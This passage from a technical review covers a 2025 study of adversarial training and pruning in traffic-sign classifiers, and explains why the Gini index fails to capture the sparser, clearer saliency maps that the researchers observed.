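*Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent gain in sparsity from adversarial training in networks that recognise American and German traffic signs. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.01 per pixel lowered the raw gradient's Gini index by 0.03 on the American signs and raised it by 0.03 on the German ones. On the American signs, the adversarially trained model was almost as accurate as the standard one (97.5 against 97.6 per cent), so this comparison avoids the large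 accuracy gaps in the later study.

Suwal and colleagues attribute the noisy maps to the low resolution of the images. Resolution can't be the whole reason, because Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed the largest gains and their images are also small. The weak attacks are another possible cause. With attacks ten times as strong, the maps looked sparser, but the index still showed little or no gain.

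The Gini index and the maps' appearance again didn't match when Suwal and colleagues pruned their trained networks, which means removing the least important weights. The index changed by at most 0.01, yet the researchers thought the maps outlined pedestrians on the signs much more clearly. The index can't detect such an improvement because it doesn't depend on where the large values are. Shuffling all the pixels of a map would destroy the outline but leave the index unchanged.
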